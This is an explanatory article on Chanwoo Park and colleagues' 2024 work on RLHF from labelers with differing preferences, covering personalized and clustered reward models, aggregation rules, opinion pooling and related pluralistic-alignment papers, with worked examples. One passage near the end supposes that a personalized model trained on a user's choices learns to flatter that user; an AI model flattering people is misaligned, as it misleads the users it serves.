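# Chanwoo Park on reinforcement learning from people with differing preferences

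## Chanwoo Park and the problem of learning from people who disagree

Chanwoo Park is a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on machine learning and game theory. Part of Park's research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models to produce answers that people prefer. The people who judge the answers, known as labelers, often want different things, such as a brief reply or a thorough one, but standard RLHF fits a single score to all their judgments. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed ways to train on feedback from people who disagree, including people who misstate their preferences to pull the model their way.

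Park studied statistics and mathematics at Seoul National University from 2016 to 2022, then moved to MIT for a doctorate, earning a master's degree along the way. Park's homepage from the second year at MIT, *About me*, names Asuman Ozdaglar as adviser and Kaiqing Zhang as a close collaborator. Both co-wrote the 2024 paper. The homepage also includes "Alignment between humans and AI" in a short list of interests, next to game theory and the theory of deep learning. Park was still at MIT in late 2025. *Nine MIT PhD students named Amazon AI Fellows* (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2025) includes Park among the fellows, and *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives MIT as Park's affiliation.

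Other work listed on dblp's *Chanwoo Park* page includes a 2024 paper from the computer vision conference CVPR on fitting a robot's behavior to its user's preferences, and *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper on human irrationality and AI safety. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained several language models together to improve their collaboration, and found that training one model alone was not enough.

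### How standard RLHF works

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers, because its developers have trained it on a large body of text and usually on some example answers. The developers then collect comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and two of the model's answers and picks the better one. Choosing between answers is easier than grading them, and it avoids the problem that two people who think equally well of an answer may give it different scores, such as seven and five out of ten.

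The next step turns these choices into a score. The developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how much people will like the answer. Since no labeler ever supplied such a number, the developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

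P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the rewards. Labelers pick A half the time if the rewards are equal, about 73% of the time if A's reward is 1 higher, and about 95% of the time if it is 3 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the labelers' choices.

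Finally, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores. Without a limit on this shift, the language model starts producing odd text that scores well because of errors in the reward model. Developers therefore maximize the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

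Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the model that maximizes reward minus penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(r / β)

Solving this for the reward shows that an answer's reward equals β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on differences between rewards. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and train the model directly on the comparisons. DPO is simpler to run, but it makes the same assumption that one reward function underlies all of the labelers' choices.

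### What one reward model does with disagreement

Suppose that 100 labelers each compare a short answer with a long one. Seventy of them always prefer short answers and 30 always prefer long ones. Write d for the reward advantage of the short answer and p for the probability of choosing it that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. The probability of the whole data set is then p^70 × (1 − p)^30, which is highest at p = 0.7. The fitted advantage is

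d = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

The reward gap of 0.85 doesn't match any of the 100 labelers. A person with that gap would pick the short answer seven times in ten, but each labeler makes the same choice every time.

Fine-tuning makes things worse for the minority. Suppose the starting model writes short and long answers equally often. By the formula above, the best model after training favors short answers by odds of exp(d/β), or (7/3)^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, it gives short answers 70% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer them. With β = 0.5, it gives them 84% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO, the odds are roughly 4,800 to 1, and the 30 people who like long answers almost never see one. Even a 55 to 45 split produces short answers 88% of the time with β = 0.1.

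The fitted reward also doesn't show whether people have different preferences or just choose inconsistently. A different group of 100 people might all share a mild preference for short answers, each picking the short one with probability 0.7. On average, their pooled comparisons would match those of the divided group and lead to the same reward model. But their disagreement would be only noise, and it would be right to average it away. Telling the two groups apart requires several comparisons from the same person, with a record of who made them. Over ten comparisons, a labeler from the divided group will choose the same length every time, while one from the noisy group will do so about 3% of the time.

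Real data sets contain plenty of disagreement. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, their labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from differences in taste.

The complaint applies only to preferences that can't be inferred from the prompt. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so if people who want short answers say so, one model can serve everyone. When the prompt doesn't show what people want, a developer who can ship only one model has to disappoint somebody, but disappointing the smaller group can do more harm. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers, not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose an answer of the wrong length harms each of the 30 people who want long answers three times as much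 as it harms each of the 70 who want short ones. Then always writing short answers does 90 units of harm, and always writing long ones does 70. The pooled comparisons would still favor short answers and wouldn't show that they do more harm.

### Pluralistic alignment

Several groups made this complaint at around the same time. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward model. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, argued that averaging over people who differ produces inaccurate rewards and poor performance for particular subgroups. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the output of standard RLHF as a "single majoritarian compromise".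 Research on AI systems that serve people whose values differ is generally called pluralistic alignment.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model can serve such people. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. A steerable model can take on a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

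These goals lead to different behavior in the 70/30 example. Overton pluralism would give both a short and a long answer, which works well for a contested moral question but badly for length, since the two together make a long reply. A steerable model could satisfy all 100 people if it knew which length each person preferred. A distributional model would write short answers 70% of the time. If it did so at random, a user would get the preferred length with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, which is lower than the 70% a model would achieve by always writing short answers. Matching a population is a sensible goal for simulating a survey or keeping minority views in circulation, but it is a poor way to please individual users.

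One method that Shapira and colleagues describe is close to the distributional idea. They learn a collection of reward functions instead of one, and require that, for any two answers, the share of reward functions that score the first higher match the share of labelers who preferred it. In the example, 70% of the reward functions would score the short answer higher. This method doesn't require a record of which labeler made which comparison, but the collection alone doesn't show which reward function suits the current user.

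### The 2024 paper and its two problems

Park and colleagues wanted to treat disagreement between labelers in a principled way, with mathematical guarantees, and they identified two difficulties.

One problem is a shortage of data. Training a separate reward model for every labeler would address the 70/30 problem, but each labeler supplies few comparisons. Suppose that 100 labelers make 50 comparisons each. A pooled reward model learns from 5,000 comparisons and a personal one from 50. Chance error shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the personal model's chance error would be about ten times as large. Pooling reduces this error but makes the model systematically wrong about people with unusual preferences, which statisticians call a trade-off between bias and variance. A few comparisons can show whether someone prefers longer answers, but a reward model has to score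 every sort of answer to every sort of question, and 50 comparisons cover little of that range.

The other difficulty arises when one model has to serve everybody. The developers must then decide how to combine the labelers' preferences, and the labelers may notice that the rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose that ten people each divide 100% between two answers according to how good they think each one is, and the developers average the results. A labeler who thinks the split should be 60/40 can report 100/0 and move the average by four percentage points. If everyone reasons this way, the developers end up recording people's tactics instead of their actual opinions.

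To address the shortage of data, Park and colleagues train many reward models but share data across labelers, either by learning a common set of features or by grouping people with similar tastes. When a single model has to serve everyone, they use explicit rules to combine either the labelers' rewards or their stated opinions. If they use stated opinions, they add payments designed to make honesty each labeler's best strategy.

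Only the many-models half has an obvious place among the three kinds of pluralism. It is a form of steerable pluralism in which a person's past comparisons steer the model, so they don't have to describe a perspective in words. The single-model half is a matter of social choice, the branch of economics and political theory that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, drew on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley to urge AI researchers to take up that theory. A single model built using social choice can still give everyone the same answer, but its developers have to choose and defend a rule for weighing people against each other, whereas in standard RLHF the pooled fit determines the weights.

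The paper has appeared under three titles. Park, Liu, Zhang and Ozdaglar posted the first version on April 30, 2024, as *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. The current version, revised on May 27, dropped "Principled" to become *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* and added Dingwen Kong, also of MIT, as an author. Park calls it *RLHF with Diverse Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* on a personal publication list.

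It also appeared at a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna that July. The bibliography of *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, identifies the workshop as *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists* (2024). The workshop's organizers worried that algorithms with good theoretical guarantees often rest on simplified settings and are hard to apply to real problems. That is a fair concern about this paper too, since its guarantees depend on assumptions about how people's preferences resemble one another.

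## Learning a reward model for each person or group

Park and colleagues deal with the shortage of data by assuming that people judge answers by the same qualities but weigh them differently. Two labelers may both notice that an answer is short and leaves out a caveat, but one likes the brevity while the other marks it down for the omission. If the assumption holds, developers can use everyone's comparisons to learn which qualities to measure, and they need each labeler's own comparisons only to learn how much that person cares about each quality.

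### Shared features and personal weights

The main method, Algorithm 1 in the paper, starts from a pretrained language model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of d numbers. A function that all labelers share condenses this list into k features, where k is much smaller than d. Each labeler i also has k personal weights. The labeler's reward for an answer A is the inner product of features and weights, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

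r_i(A) = w_i1 × f_1(A) + … + w_ik × f_k(A)

Suppose the features are brevity and detail. A short answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.4 for detail, and a long answer scores 0.2 and 0.9. A labeler with a weight of 2 on brevity and 1 on detail gives the short answer a reward of 2.2 and the long one 1.3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this labeler picks the short answer 71% of the time. Another labeler, with weights of 0.5 and 3, gives the short answer 1.65 and the long one 2.8, and picks the short one 24% of the time. Learned features don't come with names like "brevity", and the function that produces them can be a neural network.

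The algorithm fits the shared feature function and each person's weights together by maximum likelihood, looking for the combination that makes the labelers' choices most probable. Each comparison adjusts both the shared function and the weights of the person who made it. This requires a record of who made each comparison, which standard RLHF doesn't need.

The last step is to choose a language model for each labeler. As in standard RLHF, maximizing the fitted reward would exploit its errors, which are likely to be worst where comparisons are sparse. To limit this, Park and colleagues use a reinforcement learning method called pessimism. They keep every reward function that predicts nearly the same reward gaps as the fitted one on the labelers' comparisons, then pick the language model that does best under the least favorable of these functions.

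For example, suppose the data are consistent with a reward between 1 and 9 for joking answers and between 4 and 5 for plain ones. Joking answers have the higher midpoint, 5 compared with 4.5, but a pessimistic algorithm chooses plain answers because their lowest possible reward is 4 instead of 1. Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so the algorithm scores each language model by its advantage over a fixed reference set of answers, not by its absolute reward.

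For a new user, Algorithm 2 freezes the shared function and fits only that user's k weights, perhaps 16 numbers. This works only if the function's features cover what the new user cares about. If none of the original labelers cared whether an answer cited its sources, nothing in the training data would have led the model to learn a feature for it, and adjusting the weights can't make up for a missing feature.

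### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 3.1 in the paper limits how much reward a labeler loses by getting the language model from Algorithm 1 instead of the best one for that person. With high probability, and leaving out constants and a small regularization term, the loss is at most about

C × √[ k × M / (N × n) + (k + log N) / n ]

Here N is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons each one made. M is roughly the number of parameters training has to fit. C is large if the labelers rarely saw the kinds of answers the ideal model would give.

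The term with M is the error from learning the shared features, and it shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. For linear features, M is about dk + Nk, with dk parameters for the shared function and k for each person. Separate linear reward models would need Nd. With d = 4,096, k = 16 and N = 1,000, sharing takes about 82,000 parameters, while separate models take about 4.1 million, 50 times as many. With these values of d and k, sharing takes fewer parameters only if there are more than 16 people.

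The part with (k + log N)/n is the loss that comes from estimating one person's weights, and other people's comparisons can't reduce it. Five comparisons from a labeler aren't enough to determine 16 weights, even if a million other people have helped to learn the features. Because of the square root, halving this part of the loss takes four times as many comparisons from each person.

Park and colleagues construct problems, for k above 6 and enough comparisons, on which every method loses at least a constant times √(k/n). Algorithm 1's guaranteed loss matches this limit when learning the features adds comparatively little to it. For linear features, the guaranteed loss is higher than the limit because M includes Nk. However many people there are, it levels off at around k/√n, which is √k times the limit, or four times for k = 16. Park and colleagues leave closing this gap to future work.

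The guarantee also needs several assumptions:

- Each labeler's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, and choices follow a known formula such as Bradley-Terry.
- Any two sets of features that fit people's rewards equally well are the same apart from a rotation.
- There is enough data for sample averages to be close to the true ones.
- People's weights span all k directions, and do so fairly evenly.

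The last assumption, which Park and colleagues call diversity, requires labelers to disagree so that the method can learn features that will serve everyone. If every labeler put equal weight on brevity and bluntness, for example, their comparisons could reveal only the sum of the two features, and a newcomer who likes brevity and hates bluntness would get a poor reward model.

Park and colleagues also prove a weaker result that doesn't assume diversity. For linear features, the average loss across labelers still falls as more people join, but the guarantee for any particular labeler doesn't improve. Someone with unusual tastes can get a bad result even when the average loss is low, so the people whom personalization should help most also depend most on the diversity assumption.

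The constants left out of the formula grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1, they already multiply the feature-learning part of the loss by about 80. A developer can therefore use the theorem to see how the loss falls with more data, but not to decide how many comparisons to collect.

### Sorting people into groups

Fine-tuning and storing a language model for every user may be impractical. Algorithm 3 instead sorts people into K groups and trains one language model for each group. It uses the shared features from Algorithm 1 and fits a set of weights for each group, assigning each person to the group whose weights make their choices most probable. With K = 1, everyone shares one reward model, as in standard RLHF. In the example where 70 people like short answers and 30 like long ones, K = 2 would be enough to satisfy everyone.

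The choice of K again trades bias against variance, because more groups reduce the mismatch within each group but increase chance errors. In Theorem 3.4, which covers this method, the loss from chance errors falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Park and colleagues attribute this slow rate mainly to their proof, which has to hold for every possible way of assigning people to groups.

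Algorithm 3 also drops pessimism, which would require a set of plausible rewards for every possible grouping because the developers don't know for certain who belongs in which group. The theorem therefore relies on a stronger assumption, that the comparisons cover the answers of every language model under consideration and not just those of the ideal one.

Finding the best grouping exactly is a hard optimization problem, so Park and colleagues offer a practical version called ClusterDPO, which skips the reward models. It works as follows:

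1. Pick K people at random, train one language model on each person's comparisons with DPO, and assign everyone else to a group at random.
2. Draw K people at random and move each one to the language model that best fits their comparisons.
3. Train each language model for a few steps on the comparisons of the people just drawn who belong to its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then assign everyone to the best-fitting model.

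In the 70/30 example with K = 2, the two people who start the groups have the same taste 58% of the time. This is a bad start because later rounds then have to separate the two models. Theorem 3.4 assumes the algorithm has found the best grouping, which ClusterDPO may not do.

### How much each person has to say

Grouping people also requires enough comparisons from each person, and adding more people doesn't make up for having too few from each. Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) argued in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that choices between two answers can't identify hidden types of preference when each person supplies limited data.

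For example, suppose half the people in one town choose the short answer 70% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. In a second town, 8% of people always choose the short answer, 8% always choose the long one, and 84% don't care and choose at random. If each person makes two comparisons, 29% of people in each town choose the short answer twice, 29% choose the long answer twice, and 42% choose one of each. The towns also look identical with three comparisons per person, however many people take part, and can be told apart only when each person makes at least four.

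Richer feedback, such as a ranking of three answers, is one way to avoid the problem. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that two-way choices can also hide indifference. A "no preference" button would quickly reveal the difference between the two towns.

Knowing who made each comparison helps even a developer who wants a single model with the highest average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that comparisons without information about the annotators aren't enough to rank answers by average reward. In the 70/30 example, pooled comparisons favored short answers even when the wrong length did more harm to the people who wanted long ones. If people choose more consistently when they care more, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, several comparisons linked to the same person could show how strongly that person feels.

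### The test on five labelers

Park and colleagues tested their reward models on a public data set in which labelers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. They took the five labelers who made the most comparisons and used 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for validation. They built the reward models on two language models, GPT-J 6B and LLaMA3 8B, and ran each method three times.

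The experiment compared one reward model for everybody, a personal reward model for each labeler, and a version that sorted the five labelers into two clusters. The personal and clustered models came in two forms. In the linear form, Park and colleagues froze the whole language model and trained only a final layer. In the general form, they froze the first 70% of the layers. They measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the summary the labeler had chosen.

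On LLaMA3 8B, the general forms of both the personal and the clustered models beat the single reward model, with p below 0.006. The linear form of the personal model, which adjusts only the last layer, did worse than the general form.

This is decent evidence that the five labelers differed in ways that a reward model can learn. It is much weaker evidence for the theory. Park and colleagues left out pessimism because it takes too much computation, so they didn't test the algorithm that has the guarantee. There were also over 5,000 comparisons per labeler, so data wasn't scarce. The diversity assumption couldn't hold, because the weights of five people span at most five directions and the final layer of either language model has thousands of inputs. A fairer test of the central idea would use hundreds of people with perhaps 50 comparisons each, then measure how well the features work for new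 people.

### Doing without shared features

The assumption that everyone's reward uses the same features may be false. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, by Renpu Liu and colleagues at the University of Virginia, relaxes it using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient way to fine-tune large models. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a correction to some of its large matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries. In the paper's method, P-ShareLoRA, all labelers share one of the thin matrices, and each labeler has their own version of the other.

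The shared matrix allows corrections in only k directions. If people's true corrections lie partly outside those directions, the guarantee includes an error that more data can't remove, and its size depends on how much lies outside. The guarantee for an individual has a further term for how badly the shared directions fit that person, so it is again weakest for people with unusual tastes. There is also more to learn about each person than in Park and colleagues' method, because the personal part is now a matrix instead of a list of k weights.

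The Virginia group repeated the five-labeler setup with the same numbers of comparisons. On Llama-3 8B, P-ShareLoRA predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, against 73.25% for the best competing method. On GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. Over 6,190 validation comparisons, those gains are about 87 and 50 more correct predictions. Switching from GPT-J to Llama-3 improved P-ShareLoRA's accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, so on this data the language model mattered far more than the personalization method.

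The best versions of P-ShareLoRA trained on everyone's comparisons together before giving each labeler a personal matrix. That makes sense if the five labelers mostly agreed about what makes a good summary. Larger gains from personalization seem more likely on tasks where tastes differ more, such as advice or creative writing.

Other researchers have built personalization into the language model itself. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), Li, Lipton and Leqi trained a small model of each user alongside the language model. The resulting answers were closer to individual tastes than those from RLHF without personalization.

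### Whether models should be personal

*Position: Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) argues that a single reward model is built for an "average user" who may not exist, and loses information about people's values and how their preferences depend on context. It also acknowledges that personalization brings serious risks of manipulation, filter bubbles and value lock-in.

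A personal reward model could cause all three, since it learns from what people choose rather than what is good for them. Someone who tends to pick flattering answers will get a language model that flatters, and someone who prefers answers that match their politics will see fewer that challenge them. Weights fitted to last year's comparisons will keep steering the model after the person's preferences have changed. A shared model can learn to flatter too, but users with opposite politics at least pull it in opposite directions.

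A sensible compromise would be to personalize the length and tone of answers while holding all of them to the same standard of accuracy. Algorithm 1 offers no simple way to do that, because its features have no labels and one feature may mix tone with accuracy. Developers therefore can't just choose which of a person's preferences to ignore.

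## Combining many people's preferences into one model

Developers who can ship only one model can still learn a separate reward for each labeler. They then need a reward aggregation rule, which combines several people's rewards for an answer into one number. Park and colleagues propose a family of such rules, in which a single setting controls how much weight to give the people who like an answer least.

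### From the worst-off person to the best-off

If N people give an answer the rewards r_1, …, r_N, its combined reward is

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) × log[ (exp(α × r_1) + … + exp(α × r_N)) / N ]

for any α other than 0, and the ordinary average for α = 0. As α goes to minus infinity, the combined reward approaches the lowest of the individual rewards, so only the worst-off person counts. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the highest. The table shows the combined reward of two answers, one that gives two people rewards of 0 and 2 and another that gives them 1 each.

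| α | Rewards of 0 and 2 | Rewards of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1 |
| ∞ | 2 | 1 |

Algorithm 4 in the paper learns each person's rewards from shared features, as the personalized method does, and combines them for each answer. It then picks the single language model with the highest average combined reward, again using pessimism.

Theorem 4.1 gives an upper bound on how much combined reward this model loses compared with the ideal one. The bound has the same form as the one for personal models, with a constant that depends on α. Theorem 4.2 extends the lower bound for personal models to this case, so a single model still needs enough comparisons from each labeler.

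### Six axioms, and a check

Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory, citing a textbook by the economist Hervé Moulin:

- Monotonicity: raising one person's reward and leaving the others alone is an improvement.
- Symmetry: it doesn't matter which person gets which reward.
- Continuity: tiny changes in rewards don't cause sudden jumps in the collective decision.
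- Independence of unconcerned agents: a person who gets the same reward from two answers has no influence on which one ranks higher.
- Translation independence: adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the ranking.
- The Pigou-Dalton principle: moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the total stays the same and the gap narrows, is an improvement.

According to the paper, this family is the only one that meets all six, apart from rescalings that keep the same order. But half of the family breaks the Pigou-Dalton principle. Under that principle, changing rewards of 0 and 2 to 1 and 1 should count as an improvement, but the table shows that it lowers the combined reward when α = 1. The same happens for every positive α, because exp(α × r) rises more steeply as r grows, so a unit of reward adds more to the sum when it goes to someone who already has a lot. The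 average stays the same after the transfer, so it meets only a weak version of the principle, and only negative values of α favor equality.

The restriction appears in other work that draws on Moulin. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) use a similar family based on powers of the rewards instead of exponentials. Their family ranges only from the worst-off person's reward to the average. Park and colleagues' theorem needs a similar cutoff at α = 0. A developer can still choose a positive α, but can't use the axioms to justify it.

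### Comparing one person's reward with another's

The translation axiom raises a bigger problem. As the paper states it, the constant can differ from person to person, and only the average satisfies this version. With α = −1, an answer with rewards of 1 and 1 ranks above one with rewards of 0 and 2. Adding 2 to all of the first person's rewards reverses that ranking, because the equal answer becomes (3, 1), with a combined reward of 1.57, and the unequal one becomes (2, 2), with a combined reward of 2. If the constant has to be the same for everyone, the whole family satisfies the axiom, since adding c to every reward adds c to the combined reward.

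This matters because comparisons reveal only the gaps between rewards, so the first person would make the same choices before and after the change. The data show how much better one answer is than another for a given person, but they don't show whether that person is worse off than somebody else, and any rule that favors the worst-off requires that information.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* generalizes this. If a rule for combining people's rewards has to rank answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits their preferences, then under mild conditions it must be a weighted sum of those rewards, possibly plus a constant. This excludes the worst-off rule and the Nash rule, which multiplies people's rewards together. The paper recommends the plain average because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

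The problem also makes the proof of Theorem 4.1 incomplete. The proof assumes that the error in the combined reward is at most some finite multiple of the error in people's reward gaps. Suppose a labeler's true rewards for two answers are 0 and 0.5, and the fitted ones are 0.5 and 1. The error in the reward gap is zero. But at α = 1 the rule uses exp(r), which makes the fitted gap 1.07 and the true gap 0.65. No finite multiple of zero can bound the resulting error in the combined reward, so the proof works only for α = 0 unless something else fixes each person's zero point. Algorithm 4 subtracts the reward of some reference answers, but only after combining people, which doesn't cancel their individual constants.

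Averaging rewards can fail to single out a compromise. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population gives answers A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. All three answers have the same average, even though B is an obvious compromise. The Nash rule picks B because the products of the two groups' rewards are 0, 0.25 and 0. To apply the rule, Zhong and colleagues fix one constant for everybody in advance, and they acknowledge that a different constant could lead to a different best model.

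Developers could set the zero point by agreement, for example by giving everyone a reward of 0 when the model refuses to answer. They could also use Nash's bargaining rule, which can measure each person's rewards from their own worst outcome. Either choice is a moral judgment about when two people are equally badly off, and developers can't settle it by collecting more comparisons.

Even the average relies on some comparison between people. The Bradley-Terry model infers larger reward gaps from more consistent choices, so a careful labeler has more influence on the average than a distracted one who cares just as much.

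### Pooling opinions instead of rewards

Park and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't need rewards. Each labeler gives a probabilistic opinion, dividing 100% among the candidate answers. Opinion pooling then combines these into one distribution. If P_i(a) is the share that labeler i gives to answer a, the pooled share is proportional to

[ P_1(a)^α + … + P_N(a)^α ]^(1/α)

for α other than 0. At α = 1 this is the average opinion. At α = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which has a convenient property: if new evidence arrives, it doesn't matter whether the labelers update their opinions before pooling or the developers update the pooled opinion afterward.

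Suppose one labeler splits two answers 90/10 and another splits them 50/50. The average is 70/30, and the geometric mean gives 75/25. At α = 0 or below, a single labeler can veto an answer by giving it 0%. If labelers veto every answer, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. That would happen if the 70 people who always prefer short answers and the 30 who always prefer long ones reported their opinions as 100/0 and 0/100.

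The training algorithm, POP-DPO, differs from DPO only in how it chooses the winning answer. For each question with two candidate answers, it pools the labelers' opinions into a probability for each answer, draws the winner at random using those probabilities, and treats the other answer as the loser. This requires an opinion from every labeler on each question, whereas standard data sets often have just one person's choice.

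At α = 1, drawing from the pooled opinion is the same as picking a labeler at random and drawing from that person's opinion. If people's ordinary choices follow their opinions, POP-DPO has the same target as standard DPO trained on everyone's comparisons and exaggerates majorities in the same way.

Theorem 4.3 shows that pooling the opinions gives the same result as combining the rewards at the same α and converting the combined rewards into shares. The theorem assumes that everyone's rewards have a common lower bound and that opinions follow the Plackett-Luce model, in which a labeler's share for an answer is exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the answers.

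But besides a common lower bound, the proof needs the sum in the denominator to be the same for every labeler, which it may not be. Suppose one person's rewards for two answers are 0 and 2, and another's are 1 and 0. Both have a minimum of 0, but their denominators are 8.39 and 3.72. At α = 1, pooling their opinions gives shares of 0.43 and 0.57, while combining their rewards gives 0.31 and 0.69. At α = 0, both methods give 0.38 and 0.62, because the sums cancel.

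The mismatch at α = 1 arises because pooling gives the two people equal weight, while combining their rewards takes a weighted average of their opinions. The first person gets 69% of the weight in that average, because someone with larger rewards counts for more. The theorem becomes true if the developers first shift each person's rewards so that the sums match, which is another way to fix the zero points.

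### The experiment with three quality scores

Park and colleagues tried Algorithm 4, without pessimism, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained three reward functions, for accuracy, coverage and coherence, using a data set in which labelers had rated summaries on each quality. They then combined these three rewards, rather than different people's rewards, at α = −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞, and fine-tuned a language model for each setting.

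The paper prints the resulting summaries for five posts but doesn't report any measurements, so readers can't tell whether a low α improved the weakest of the three qualities or how much it worsened the other two. The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is working out whether one person is worse off than another. A developer can decide how much accuracy matters relative to coherence without making that comparison. Neither of the paper's experiments tests POP-DPO.

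### Two other ways to build a single model

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues sort labelers into groups and learn a reward model for each group. In every round of training, they find the group with the lowest reward under the current language model and update the language model to raise that group's reward.

MaxMin-RLHF resembles Agg_α with α = −∞, but Chakraborty and colleagues average each group's reward over answers and then take the lowest average, while Park and colleagues take the lowest reward for each answer and then average over answers. Suppose one group gets a reward of 1 from short answers and 0 from long ones, and another group has the opposite tastes. Every answer has a lowest reward of 0, so Park and colleagues' rule gives the model no reason to prefer one length. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a model that writes each length half the time gives both groups an average of 0.5,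 which is better than always writing one length. A group's high rewards on some prompts can also offset its low rewards on others.

Chakraborty and colleagues have better experimental evidence, although their labelers were simulated. In their GPT-2 experiment, 80% of the labelers wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

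In a larger test with the Tulu2-7B model, GPT-4 simulated users with conflicting preferences. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model trained on equal amounts of data from the two groups, the figures were 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

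Serving the worst-off group first also has a drawback that these tests don't measure. A group of three people counts as much as a group of three thousand, so the result depends heavily on how the developers divide people into groups.

Zhong and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in March 2024, a month before Park and colleagues posted theirs, and the methods are similar. Zhong and colleagues learn each party's reward from shared features and then choose one model pessimistically, using the average, the Nash rule or the worst-off rule. Their guarantee covers only linear rewards, while Park and colleagues allow features from a neural network. For linear features, both guarantees level off with many parties.

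They also handle preferences that no reward can represent, such as a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case they look for a model whose answers have at least an even chance of being preferred to those of any other model. Their experiments are small simulations, not tests on language models.

Decision-makers may not need to choose a rule in advance. Shapira and colleagues describe a method that builds a small portfolio of models, in which each of a wide range of rules has at least one nearly optimal model. Decision-makers still have to pick a model, but they can compare what the models do instead of arguing about the value of α.

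### How well standard training combines preferences

Standard RLHF and DPO also combine people's preferences, though nobody chooses the rule. With enough data, they rank answers by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives in the data set. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how this can go wrong with three equally common types of people:

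| Type | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries both have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO ranks them first. The strong preferences of the first two types have little effect, because a person can't do more than choose the same answer every time. The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives the developers included. In another example from the paper, raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

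In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that Bradley-Terry training can violate Pareto optimality, so even when everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model can score the preferred answer lower.

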